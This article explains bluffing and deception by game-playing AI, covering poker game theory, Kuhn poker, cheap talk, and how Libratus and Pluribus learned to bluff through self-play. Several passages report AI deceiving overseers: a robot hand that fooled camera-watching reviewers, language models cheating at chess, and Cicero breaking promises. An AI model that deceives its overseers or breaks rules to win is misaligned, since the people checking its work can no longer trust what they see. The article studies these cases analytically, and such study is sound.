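# Bluffing and deception by AI in Diplomacy, poker and Stratego

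## Why do chess and Go say little about AI honesty, and how do these three games differ?

The rules of poker, Stratego and Diplomacy let players mislead each other, and players often gain by doing so. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers built programs that play each game at or above the level of human experts. These programs bluff and conceal what they hold, and the Diplomacy program also breaks promises. Chess and Go programs became far stronger than any human player without deceiving their opponents.

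The lack of deception by vastly superhuman chess and Go programs is weak evidence that advanced AI will be honest when lying helps, because those games gave the programs no reason to deceive. Both players see the whole board, and neither has to rely on what the other says. Even if a player could create a false impression, it would gain nothing against an opponent who reads the position and answers well.

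People draw conclusions about advanced AI from chess programs. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero as a preview of superintelligence and concludes that enormous strength still falls short of omnipotence. Chess may be a fair basis for claims about capability, but it reveals little about honesty because its rules remove what an observer would want to measure.

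### What chess and Go leave out

Chess and Go are games of perfect information, which means that every player sees the whole position. Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) explains that because chess has no element of chance once play begins, and both players know every previous move, any position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw if both sides play correctly. For most positions nobody can compute which it is, but the answer does not depend on what either player believes. Choosing a move can be hard, but the goal is simple. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes it as picking the move that leads to the most valuable position.

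For this reason, John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, reportedly refused to count chess as a game. He called it "a well-defined form of computation" and said that real life "consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception". Jacob Bronowski recalled the words from a conversation in a wartime taxi, and Today in Science History's *Bluff Quotes* cautions that they are presumably not verbatim.

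Chess players set traps, and people fall into them, but everything a player needs to see through a trap is on the board. A move that works only if the opponent errs is a worse move against an opponent who does not. Strong human players seem to agree. Lyman (2009) writes in *Serious pursuers rarely bluff*, a newspaper chess column, that competitive chess has little room for deception because there is little to hide. The column's nearest exception is the world champion Mikhail Tal, who worried about his own risky play until he realised that it unsettled his opponents even more, an effect it is unlikely to have on a program that searches for the best reply.

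*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an experiment with language models playing the social game *Among Us*, describes deception as "an emergent property of optimization under partial observability and social reward". Chess and Go have neither partial observability nor social reward. Deception probably doesn't require both, though, since two-player poker has hidden cards but almost no social side, and Brown and Sandholm (2017) still call bluffing a necessary part of any competitive strategy for it.

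Players can deceive each other without talking. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) groups poker with chess and Go as purely adversarial games in which communication has no value. That is true of conversation, but a bet in poker still works as a kind of message, since it gives the other players evidence, which can be false, about cards they cannot see.

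The programs discussed so far can only make moves within a game. General-purpose language models can also act outside it, and Schneier on Security's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025) reports that some of them sometimes cheated when playing against a chess engine they could not beat.

### The basic game theory

In a game of imperfect information, some players know things that others do not, such as the cards in their hand or the rank of a piece. A bluff is an action that misrepresents a hidden card or piece, so players cannot bluff without hidden information.

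Chess, Go, Stratego and two-player poker are all zero-sum games, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. In such games, a player with full information can take the highest-value action every time. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) calls this approach theoretically unsound when information is hidden.

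Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), show the problem with a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which player 1 chooses first but keeps the choice secret, and player 2 then chooses. Suppose a program in player 1's seat looks one move ahead, as a chess program would, and assumes that player 2 will pick each option a third of the time. Counting a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, the value of Rock is

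(1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −1) + (1/3 × 0) = 0.

The calculated values of Paper and Scissors are also zero. All three choices look equally good, so the program may as well play Rock every time. Player 2 can then win every time by switching to Paper, and the true value of Rock falls to −1. In this game, unlike in chess, the value of a choice depends on how often the player makes it.

The remedy is a mixed strategy, a rule for choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities. If a player chooses Rock, Paper or Scissors at random with equal probability, no opponent can do better than tie on average. When both players do this, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent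 does, as long as the rules favour neither side or the players take turns in the better seat.

Programs usually find such strategies through self-play, in which a program learns by playing copies of itself. It starts with random moves and shifts towards the ones that turn out well. Bakhtin and colleagues note that in finite two-player zero-sum games, certain self-play methods will in principle arrive at a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. In practice, the game may be far too large for any program to fully reach such a strategy.

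With three or more players, the guarantee no longer holds. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing around the ring is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many. If each player works out a different equilibrium and takes their place in it, the players will probably not be evenly spaced.

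Diplomacy is even less like chess because it is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, so both alliance and betrayal can help a player. Two neighbours can both take territory from a third and still be rivals for the win. Self-play alone works poorly in this setting. Bakhtin and colleagues found that a self-play method that was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy did poorly in games with several humans, because its play did not fit what human allies expect of each other.

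### Poker, Stratego and Diplomacy

No-limit Texas hold'em gives each player two private cards, which makes 1,326 possible hands. Five shared cards are dealt face up in three stages. Players bet in four rounds, one before the shared cards and one after each stage. A player facing a bet may match it, raise it, or fold, which means giving up the hand and any money already bet. "No-limit" means that a player can bet their whole stack of chips. If two or more players are still in after the last round, they show their cards and the best five-card hand wins the pot. If everybody else folds before that, the remaining player takes the pot without showing any cards. This last rule makes bluffing possible, since a large bet on a weak hand wins if it persuades the others to fold.

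Stratego looks more like chess. Two players each secretly arrange 40 pieces at their own end of a ten-by-ten board, and each can see where the enemy pieces are but not what they are. The players take turns moving one piece. When a piece attacks another, both players reveal their pieces' ranks and the weaker piece leaves the board, or both leave if they are equal. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag, which cannot move. The Marshal, ranked 10, is the strongest piece, but the Spy, the weakest piece that can move, captures it if the Spy is the one attacking. A Scout, ranked 2, is nearly as weak as the Spy but can travel any distance in a straight line. No other piece can move more than one square, so a long move reveals the Scout, but a player can hide its identity by moving it one square at a time, as almost any piece that can move would.

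Stratego players hide a great deal from each other. Sokota and colleagues put the number of possible piece configurations above 10³³. *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (2022), an article by the DeepMind team that built a program for the game, adds that play often lasts hundreds of moves and that a piece's identity typically becomes known only in battle. A player can therefore act on a wrong guess about a piece for a long time.

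Diplomacy has seven players, each controlling a European power on a map of the continent. They compete for cities and regions called supply centres. Whoever controls a majority of these wins, but the surviving players can also agree to a draw. Each turn begins with private talks between pairs of players, who may say whatever they like. Then all the players give orders to their units at the same time.

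All units are equally strong, so a unit that attacks alone usually fails. To help it, another unit can be ordered to "support" it, lending its strength instead of moving. In an example from *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022), a red unit in Burgundy and a blue unit in Gascony both try to enter Paris, and neither succeeds. If a second red unit, in Picardy, supports the one in Burgundy, red takes Paris. A unit may also support another player's unit, and much of the negotiation consists of players asking each other for this support.

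Players don't have to give the support they promised. Game theorists call such promises cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and that a player gives up nothing to send. All orders take effect together, so a player who relied on a broken promise finds out too late to respond that turn. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) explains why players keep breaking promises. The seven powers start roughly balanced, so nobody gets far without an alliance, but alliances break down because players ultimately want to win alone.

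| Game | Hidden information | Players | Language | Room for alliances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | None | 2 | None | None |
| No-limit Texas hold'em | Each player's two private cards | 2 or more | Not needed; bets carry the information | None with two players; with more, the rules forbid collusion |
| Stratego | The rank of each piece until it fights | 2 | None | None |
| Diplomacy | Other players' private talks and coming orders; the units are in plain view | 7 | Free, private and non-binding | Essential |

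Four programs supply most of the evidence on how AI behaves in these games:

- Libratus (2017), which Brown and Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four top professionals at two-player hold'em.
- Pluribus (2019), which Brown and Sandholm built for Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, beat elite professionals at six-player hold'em.
- DeepNash (2022), from Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind, reached the top three on Gravon, a large online platform for Stratego.
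- Cicero (2022), from Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta, ranked in the top tenth of players in an online Diplomacy league.

Ataraxos has surpassed DeepNash at Stratego. Sokota and colleagues trained it for a few thousand dollars, and it beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated human player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

### Opponents and overseers

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes defining deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A program that bluffs at poker has deceived somebody under this definition. The definition is based on behaviour so that nobody has to settle whether a program literally has beliefs or intentions. It covers a poker bluff and a false report to a supervisor equally well. This breadth is convenient, but it is also a drawback for judging AI honesty, because it matters a lot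 who ends up with the false belief.

An opponent is another player in the game. In Diplomacy this includes a temporary ally, who may rely on the program's word but has no authority over it. An overseer is the person or process that trains, evaluates or supervises the system. When Libratus bluffed a professional, the researchers at Carnegie Mellon could look up the cards it held and the probabilities behind its bet, which the professional could not see.

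An AI can deceive an overseer even when it has no opponent. Park and colleagues describe an OpenAI experiment in which human reviewers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by approving its better attempts. The reviewers watched through a single camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which made it look as if it was holding the ball, and the reviewers approved. Its training rewarded this false appearance even though the system had no awareness of the reviewers.

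Safety researchers worry mostly about AI deceiving its overseers and users. Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) states the aim as preventing AI models from deceiving their designers or users about the models' intentions. The rules of poker, Stratego and Diplomacy let players deceive only their opponents. Researchers still build hidden-information games to measure honesty, as *Four Bridges* (2026) did with eight frontier models. A system can gain by deceiving in such games, unlike in chess and Go. But they are better tests of AI honesty only if a system's conduct towards opponents predicts its conduct towards the people responsible for it.

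## Why does the best play in a game with hidden cards include bluffing?

In a small enough card game, anyone can calculate exactly how much a player gains by deceiving an opponent. Suppose two poker players, the bettor and the caller, are in the last round of betting with 100 in the pot. The bettor is equally likely to have a hand that is certain to win or one that is certain to lose, and only the bettor knows which. The bettor can either check (decline to bet), in which case the stronger hand takes the pot, or bet exactly 100. If the bettor bets, the caller must either fold and give up the pot or call by putting in 100 too, in which case the stronger hand takes everything.

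Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, call this situation Basic Endgame and give a real hand that comes close to it. In five-card stud, each player has four cards face up and one face down. One player shows a 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the other shows a pair of kings with a 2 and a 3. The first player wins with a straight if their hidden card is a 4 or a 9, and loses otherwise.

### What a bluff is worth

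If both players could see all the cards, the caller would fold against every winning hand and call every losing one. The bettor would take the pot half the time and average 50. (The money already in the pot counts as belonging to neither player.)

A bettor who bets only with winning hands gains nothing from hiding the cards. The caller works out that a bet always means a winning hand and folds every time, so the bettor still averages 50. Betting with every hand also averages 50, because the caller then always calls, and the bettor wins 200 half the time and loses 100 half the time.

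Now suppose the bettor bets with every winner and half the losers. Four typical hands then include two winners, one bluff and one losing hand that the bettor checks.

| Bettor's hands | Result if the caller always folds | Result if the caller always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Two winners | 100 + 100 | 200 + 200 |
| One loser, bet as a bluff | 100 | −100 |
| One loser, checked | 0 | 0 |
| Average per hand | 75 | 75 |

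The bettor averages 75 whether the caller calls, folds or mixes the two. The extra 25 comes out of the caller's share of the pot.

The bluffs themselves earn nothing on average against good play. The caller's best strategy, derived below, is to call half the time, so a bluff wins 100 as often as it loses 100. The profit comes from the winning hands, which now earn 150 on average instead of 100 because the caller can no longer fold to every bet without losing too much to bluffs.

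### How often to bluff and how often to call

The same reasoning works for any pot P and any bet B. Let q be the share of bets that are bluffs. A caller who calls wins P + B against a bluff and loses B against a real hand, while folding gains and loses nothing. The two choices are equally good when

q(P + B) − (1 − q)B = 0, so q = B/(P + 2B).

If the bettor bluffs more often than this, the caller gains by calling every bet. If the bettor bluffs less often, the caller gains by folding every time.

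Let c be the share of bets that the caller calls. A bluff wins P when the caller folds and loses B when the caller calls, while checking a losing hand gains nothing. The bettor is indifferent between the two when

(1 − c)P − cB = 0, so c = P/(P + B).

When the pot is 100 and the bet is 100, the best play is for the bettor to bluff with one bet in three and for the caller to call half the time. If the caller calls less often than that, the bettor should bluff with every losing hand, and if the caller calls more often, the bettor should stop bluffing.

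Larger bets support more bluffing. These are the figures for a pot of 100 when the bettor has the winning hand half the time:

| Bet | Share of bets that are bluffs | Share of bets the caller calls | Bettor's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25% | 67% | 67 |
| 100 | 33% | 50% | 75 |
| 200 | 40% | 33% | 83 |
| 1,000 | 48% | 9% | 95 |

The formula for q fixes the share of *bets* that are bluffs. How often the bettor should bluff with a losing hand depends on how often the bettor has a winner. In an example from Friedman's *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* (1971), the bet equals the pot and the bettor appears to have the winning hand a quarter of the time. The bettor should then bluff with one losing hand in six. In 24 hands, that makes 6 real bets and 3 bluffs, so a third of the bets are still bluffs.

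When the chance of a winning hand is at least (P + B)/(P + 2B), or two thirds in the main example, the bettor can bet every time. Even if the bettor bluffs with every losing hand, bluffs are too rare to make calling profitable, so the caller can do no better than fold.

A second round of betting makes bluffing more common. Suppose the bettor has the winning hand a third of the time and each bet equals the pot at that moment. With one round, the bettor should bluff with a quarter of the losing hands and wins an average of 50 from a pot of 100. With two rounds, according to Ferguson and Ferguson's formulas, the bettor should bluff in the first round with five eighths of the losing hands and wins an average of 75. Five in nine first bets are then bluffs. The bettor gives up most of these bluffs before the second bet, so one in three second bets is a bluff, the same proportion as with a single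 round.

### Kuhn poker

In the betting example, only one player has a secret. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn solved a game in which both players do. He wanted to show that mathematics could handle bluffing, which people generally regarded as a matter of psychology.

The pack has three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Each player puts one unit into the pot and draws a card. The first player bets one unit or passes. If the first player bets, the second player calls or folds. If the first player passes, the second player can pass or bet. If both pass, the higher card wins. If the second player bets, the first player calls or folds.

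Nobody should fold a 3 or call with a 1. The remaining choices have a known equilibrium, in which the first player picks any number *a* between 0 and 1/3 and plays as follows:

- With a 1, bet with probability *a*, as a bluff. Otherwise pass, and fold if the second player bets.
- With a 2, pass, and call a bet with probability *a* + 1/3.
- With a 3, bet with probability 3*a*. Otherwise pass, and call any bet.

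The second player has only one best strategy. If the first player passes, the second always bets with a 3, bluffs with a 1 a third of the time and passes with a 2. If the first player bets, the second always calls with a 3, calls with a 2 a third of the time and folds with a 1.

The first player bets three times as often with a 3 as with a 1, so a quarter of these bets are bluffs. The formula B/(P + 2B) also gives a quarter for a pot of 2 and a bet of 1.

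The game is worth −1/18 of a unit per hand to the first player. This is easiest to check when *a* is 0, so that the first player always begins by passing. The six possible deals are equally likely:

| First player's card | Second player's card | After the first player passes | First player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | The second player passes and wins | −1 |
| 1 | 3 | The second player bets and the first folds | −1 |
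| 2 | 1 | The second player bluffs a third of the time; the first calls a third of the bluffs | +2/3 |
| 2 | 3 | The second player bets; the first calls a third of the time | −4/3 |
| 3 | 1 | The second player bluffs a third of the time and the first calls | +4/3 |
| 3 | 2 | The second player passes and loses | +1 |

The results add up to −1/3, and dividing by six deals gives −1/18.

At *a* = 0 the first player never bluffs, and their expected result is no worse. But they must then also pass with every 3. Kuhn calls this underbidding, and it hides a strong hand instead of a weak one. The second player needs to bluff. If a rule stopped them from betting with a 1, Kuhn's payoff matrix gives a value of +1/18 to the first player, so the second player's advantage would become an equally large disadvantage.

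Hidden cards don't always make bluffing worthwhile, though. Kuhn also varied the size of the bet. Once it reaches twice the ante (the unit each player puts in at the start), neither player needs to bluff, and each player's average winnings are exactly zero. After a pass, a player who bluffs with a 1 faces a 3 half the time and loses the whole bet, which is too much to risk for the pot.

### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's bluff

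The idea that good play requires bluffing is older than Kuhn's game. Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern analysed poker in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the founding book of game theory. *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, by Ferguson and Ferguson, sets out a version in which each player's hand is a random number between 0 and 1. Both players put in one unit, and the first player then bets or checks. If the bet is 2, the size of the pot, the first player should bet with hands above 7/9 or below 1/9 and check with the rest. The second player should call with hands above 5/9. A third of the first player's bets are bluffs, as in the main example.

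The first player bluffs with the worst hands because they almost never win if the player checks. A middling hand can still win that way, so bluffing with it gives up that chance. Both kinds of hand will probably lose if the other player calls.

The first player in this model never has to randomise, since the hand alone determines whether to bet. The opponent still cannot tell a bluff from a strong bet, because the deal is already random. Norman shows in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* that this equilibrium disappears if the first player can choose among many bet sizes. In Norman's solution for that case, the first player bluffs at random with weak hands.

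### Why chess needs no randomising

Poker players announce every action after the deal. Ferguson and Ferguson point out that without the hidden cards, poker would be a game of perfect information.

In a zero-sum game with perfect information and alternating moves, a player never needs to randomise. Whoever makes the last move can see which option is best and take it. The player who moves before that can predict this reply and choose accordingly, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier move, back to the start of the game. So every position has at least one move that is as good as any random mixture of moves. The player loses nothing by being predictable, because the opponent sees each move before answering it.

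In the betting example, being predictable costs the bettor 25. A caller who knows that the bettor never bluffs, or always does, can respond as well as if the cards were face up.

### Why words are different from bets

Suppose the bettor can also talk. If saying "I have the winning hand" made the caller fold more often, the bettor would say it with every losing hand, and the caller would soon learn to ignore it.

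In any two-player zero-sum game, neither player can gain from cheap talk. Wolitzky (2024) states in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that every equilibrium gives the players the same payoffs as "babbling", in which the speaker's messages have nothing to do with what the speaker knows. The listener can always ignore the messages, so talk cannot leave the listener worse off than babbling would. The speaker can always send the same message whatever the truth is, so talk cannot leave the speaker worse off either. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, both must get exactly what they would get from babbling.

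A bet carries information because a bluff costs 100 whenever the caller calls, which limits how often the bettor bluffs. Before the bettor acts, the caller thinks the bettor has a winning hand with probability 1/2. That probability rises to 2/3 after a bet and falls to zero after a check. Bluffing works because the bettor usually does have a winning hand when betting.

Words begin to matter when the two players share some interests. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a firm deciding whether to give an applicant, Sally, a demanding job or an easy one. The firm can believe what Sally says about her ability if she would be happiest in the job that suits it, because she then has no reason to lie. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, the firm learns nothing from what she says.

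Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens between these extremes. A sender knows a number that the receiver does not, and the receiver chooses an action that affects them both. In a standard version, the number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The receiver wants the action to match the number, but the sender wants it to be higher by a fixed amount, called the bias. The receiver would expect an exact report to be exaggerated, so the sender can credibly say only roughly where the number lies.

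With a bias of 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two messages, "low" for numbers below 0.3 and "high" for the rest. The receiver responds with the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender whose number is exactly 0.3 would like an action of 0.4, which is equally far from both, and so has no preference between the messages. Senders with lower numbers prefer "low" and those with higher numbers prefer "high". Up to seven messages can be credible if the bias shrinks to 0.01, but the sender can say nothing useful if it is 0.25 or more.

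The receiver in this model is never fooled, because the sender's messages are vague but accurate. The model explains why a listener would believe anything at all, and a lie cannot work without some belief.

Diplomacy players talk mostly about their plans. Farrell and Rabin ask whether a speaker would want to carry out a stated plan if the listener believed it, and whether the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if it were true. They apply these questions to two hunters, who each get 9 if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts rabbits gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing.

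Suppose one hunter says, "I plan to hunt stag." If the other believes it, the speaker does best by keeping the promise, since hunting stag then earns 9 and hunting rabbits earns 8. But a speaker who has decided to hunt rabbits would say the same thing, because being believed raises the payoff from 7 to 8. The economist Robert Aumann argued that the listener should therefore ignore the promise. Farrell and Rabin suspect that talk would still greatly help the hunters coordinate, and they note that people lie less than game theory suggests they should.

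A promise of support in Diplomacy is similar. Allies can both gain by working together, so each has some reason to believe the other's promises. A player who plans to attack an ally has just as much reason to promise support, since an ally who believes the promise may leave a border undefended. Players therefore have an incentive to lie to each other. In two-player poker and Stratego, an opponent has no reason to believe anything a player says, so the incentive is to bluff through bets and moves.

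## How did Libratus and Pluribus come to bluff at poker?

Libratus and Pluribus developed strategies that included bluffing by playing against themselves, without any records of human games. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm gave each program the rules of poker and an algorithm for improving its play, but no instructions to bluff. When Eadicicco (2017), in *This Researcher Programmed the Perfect Poker-Playing Computer*, asked Sandholm how he had taught Libratus to bluff, he replied, "Bluffing is not really programmed in."

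Libratus and Pluribus learned by a method called counterfactual regret minimisation, which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007) introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. According to Brown and Sandholm, every competitive Texas hold'em program in the six years to 2019 used some version of it.

### How a bluff emerges from practice

Regret, in this method, is a number that the program stores for each action at each decision point. It is a running total of how much better that action would have done than the program's actual mix of actions. The algorithm repeats four steps, millions of times or more:

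1. Choose one player to update and play out a practice hand. Every player follows their current strategy, which at the start is completely random.
2. At each of the chosen player's decisions, work out what every available action would have won.
3. Average these amounts, weighting each by the current probability of the action. Add to each action's regret the difference between what it would have won and this average.
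4. From then on, choose actions in proportion to their regrets and ignore any action whose regret is negative. If no action has a positive regret, choose among them all with equal probability.

The second step is possible because the program plays every seat. It can find out what would have happened after a different bet by looking up how its own copies would have responded. The "counterfactual" in the name refers to these hypothetical outcomes.

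The bettor and caller from the previous section show how this leads to bluffing. Suppose the pot is 100, the bet is 50, and the bettor always bets with a winning hand. The bettor still has to learn how often to bluff with a losing hand, and the caller has to learn how often to call. Each starts at 50% and adjusts after each repetition, or iteration.

In the first iteration, a bluff wins 100 half the time and loses 50 half the time, so it wins 25 on average. Checking a losing hand wins nothing. The bettor does each half the time and averages 12.5. Bluffing therefore gets a regret of +12.5 and checking gets −12.5, calculated from the payoffs alone. Only bluffing has a positive regret, so in the second iteration the bettor bluffs with every losing hand instead of half of them.

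The caller has been learning too. Random bluffing made calls profitable, so in the second iteration the caller calls every bet, and each bluff loses 50. Because the bettor always bluffs, its average is also −50, and its regret for bluffing stays at 12.5. Its regret for checking rises by 50 to 37.5. In the third iteration the bettor bluffs with probability 12.5/(12.5 + 37.5), or 25%.

| Iteration | Bettor bluffs with a losing hand | Caller calls a bet | Average result of a bluff | Result of calling, per winning and losing hand dealt |
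|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | +25 | +25 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | −50 | +100 |
| 3 | 25% | 100% | −50 | −12.5 |
| 4 to 6 | 0% | 100% | −50 | −50 |
| 7 | 0% | 20% | +70 | −50 |
| 8 and 9 | 0% | 0% | +100 | −50 |
| 10 | 66% | 0% | +100 | +48 |

In the fourth iteration the bettor stops bluffing, so the caller faces only winning hands and learns to fold. Once the caller folds every time, a bluff would win 100, and the bluff's regret rises until the bettor starts bluffing again in the tenth iteration.

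The strategies keep swinging like this, but with more practice their averages approach the game's equilibrium, in which the bettor bluffs with 33% of losing hands and the caller calls 67% of bets. Over these ten iterations, the averages are 24% and 57%. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* works through a longer example that solves Kuhn poker.

### Why the average approaches an equilibrium

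In *Game Theory*, a set of university slides, Nebel and Mattmüller state that if both players in a zero-sum game choose actions in proportion to their regrets, their average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium.

This happens because the rule drives each player's average regret towards zero. Suppose that after many iterations the bettor has won an average of *u* per hand and neither player's average regret exceeds a small amount *e*. Then no fixed strategy would have won the bettor more than *u* + *e* per hand against the caller's play, and no fixed strategy would have let the caller hold the bettor below *u* − *e*.

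A bettor who plays their average strategy is therefore sure of at least *u* − *e*, and a caller who plays theirs loses at most *u* + *e*. Neither can gain more than 2*e* by changing strategy. As *e* shrinks, the two average strategies get closer to an exact equilibrium.

A full game of poker involves a long sequence of decisions, rather than one per player as in the toy game. Zinkevich and colleagues showed that the program can keep separate regrets at each decision point if it accounts for how likely the cards and the other players are to lead there. Making all these regrets small makes the regret for the whole game small.

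### Libratus

Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, more than any computer could visit. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* explains how Libratus handled this with three modules.

The first module solved a simplified game with only a selection of bet sizes, since there is little difference between betting $100 and $101. The game also treated similar hands as identical in the last two betting rounds, which reduced 2.4 billion possibilities in the final round to 1.25 million groups. Libratus practised on this smaller game to produce what Brown and Sandholm call the blueprint strategy.

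The blueprint alone did not beat Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program. It lost by 8 thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet that one player makes at the start of each hand) per hand played, with a margin of error of 15, which is roughly a tie. The complete Libratus won by 63 thousandths, with a margin of error of 28.

Most of the improvement came from the second module. Libratus followed the blueprint in the first two betting rounds, where the simplified game treated every hand separately. When play reached the third round, it calculated a new, more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand.

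A chess program can analyse an endgame without considering how the game began, but a poker program cannot analyse the end of a hand in isolation. As Brown and Sandholm (2017) explain in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, the best strategy in one part of the game may depend on parts that play never reached. If Libratus assumed that its opponent had followed the blueprint up to that point, the opponent could exploit this by playing differently.

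Libratus protected itself by letting the simulated opponent choose, for each hand they might hold, between playing on against the new strategy and taking the amount that the blueprint expected that hand to win. If a new strategy let some hands win more than that amount, the opponent would play on with those hands and the strategy would do badly. The calculation therefore favoured strategies that left the opponent no better off with any hand they were likely to hold.

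Brown and Sandholm tested this protection on small versions of poker, where they could calculate how much a strategy would lose to the opponent best able to exploit it. In one version, recalculating without the protection increased that loss from 41 to 397, while recalculating with it reduced the loss to 10. In another version, the unprotected method did better, and Libratus used that method once per hand, when play first reached the third round.

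Libratus also recalculated whenever the opponent bet an amount missing from the simplified game, instead of treating a bet of $150, say, as if it were $100 or $200. In a small test game, recalculating cut the worst-case loss from 1,465 to 119.

Each night of the match, the third module chose three bet sizes that the professionals had often used in the first betting round and that were far from any size in the blueprint, then calculated proper responses to them. Libratus thus used the professionals' bets to find gaps in its own strategy. Earlier poker programs had typically studied their opponents for mistakes to exploit, but Libratus mostly avoided this because a player who departs from equilibrium to exploit someone can be exploited in return.

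The match took place at a casino in Pittsburgh in January 2017. Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all specialists in the two-player game, played 120,000 hands over 20 days for shares of a $200,000 prize pool. They studied the program together between sessions. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, they responded to its strength late in the hand by betting more aggressively early on.

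Libratus won by $1,766,250 in chips, or 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and finished ahead of each of its four opponents. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, which means that luck alone would produce a margin this large in about one in 5,000 matches between equal players. The calculation treats the hands as independent, which is not quite true because both sides adapted during the match, but the margin is so large that this hardly matters.

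### Pluribus

Pluribus plays against five opponents instead of one, which makes the game far larger. It also has a blueprint from self-play, but relies on it only in the first betting round. In later rounds it always searches for a better strategy during play.

The search cannot simply look a few moves ahead as a chess program does, for the reason shown earlier with Rock-Paper-Scissors. Libratus avoided the problem by always calculating to the end of the hand, but that would take far too long with several opponents still in.

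Pluribus can stop its search sooner because it allows for changes of strategy after the stopping point. In the search, each player then chooses among four strategies for the rest of the hand: the blueprint and three versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. Pluribus makes each version by multiplying the probability of that action by five and rescaling the rest. A strategy that bluffs too often does badly in this search because the simulated opponents can switch to the version that calls more.

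*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) introduced the method for two players and let only the opponent choose among strategies. Brown and Sandholm found that this made the program too defensive, so in Pluribus every player chooses, including the program itself. They estimate that stopping the search early reduced the computing power and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000. *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) calls the method the key technique in Pluribus and adds that very few strategies are enough for strong play.

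#### Planning for every possible hand

To keep its bets from revealing its cards, Pluribus first calculates what it would do with every hand it could be holding, then looks up the action for its actual cards.

Pluribus tracks how its play so far would look to an observer who could not see its cards. To that observer, every possible hand is equally likely at the start. After each betting round, Pluribus updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If Pluribus raised, for example, hands it would have folded drop out, and hands it would have raised become more likely.

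The search then looks for a strategy that works for all of these hands together. If Pluribus bet only with the strong ones, the simulated opponents would do best by folding, so bluffing with some weak ones would become profitable, as it did for the bettor in the toy game. When Pluribus bets, its opponents therefore have to consider both strong and weak hands.

Pluribus departs from the theory by acting on the last strategy that its search produces, although even in two-player games only the average strategy has a theoretical guarantee. Brown and Sandholm chose the last strategy because the average can still contain some bad actions from early in the search. They accept that this choice might in principle make Pluribus easier to exploit, but they judge its play too unpredictable for anyone to do so in practice.

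#### Six players and no guarantee

The argument that average strategies approach an equilibrium works only when there are two players and one's loss is the other's gain. With six players, one player's loss may go to any of the other five. Low regret still means that each player did about as well as the best single strategy would have done against the others' actual play, but the six average strategies may not form an equilibrium.

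An exact equilibrium also would not make Pluribus safe from losing, as the Lemonade Stand Game showed. Brown and Sandholm therefore stopped aiming for an equilibrium and instead aimed for a program that consistently beat elite professionals.

The Pluribus paper does not fully explain why self-play worked anyway, but there are plausible reasons. The algorithm provably discards some kinds of bad action in any finite game, with any number of players. Early in its practice, Pluribus also experimented with "limping" (matching the big blind instead of raising or folding), a weak habit that human players warn against. It gradually abandoned this except in the one seat where it makes sense.

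Poker players also have little reason to cooperate. Facebook AI (2019) points out that they have few chances to communicate or collude, and that existing self-play methods can fail even in very simple coordination games. Good players fold most hands early, so many pots come down to two or three people, and much of the play is probably close to the two-player case.

#### The matches

In the main experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. In a separate experiment, professionals each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. The copies could not collude against the human, because Pluribus does not adapt to its opponents or identify them.

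| Match | Hands | Pluribus's margin (thousandths of a big blind per hand) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus against five professionals | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| Five copies against Darren Elias | 5,000 | 40 | 22 |
| Five copies against Chris Ferguson | 5,000 | 25 | 20 |
| Five copies against Linus Loeliger | 5,000 | 5 | 10 |

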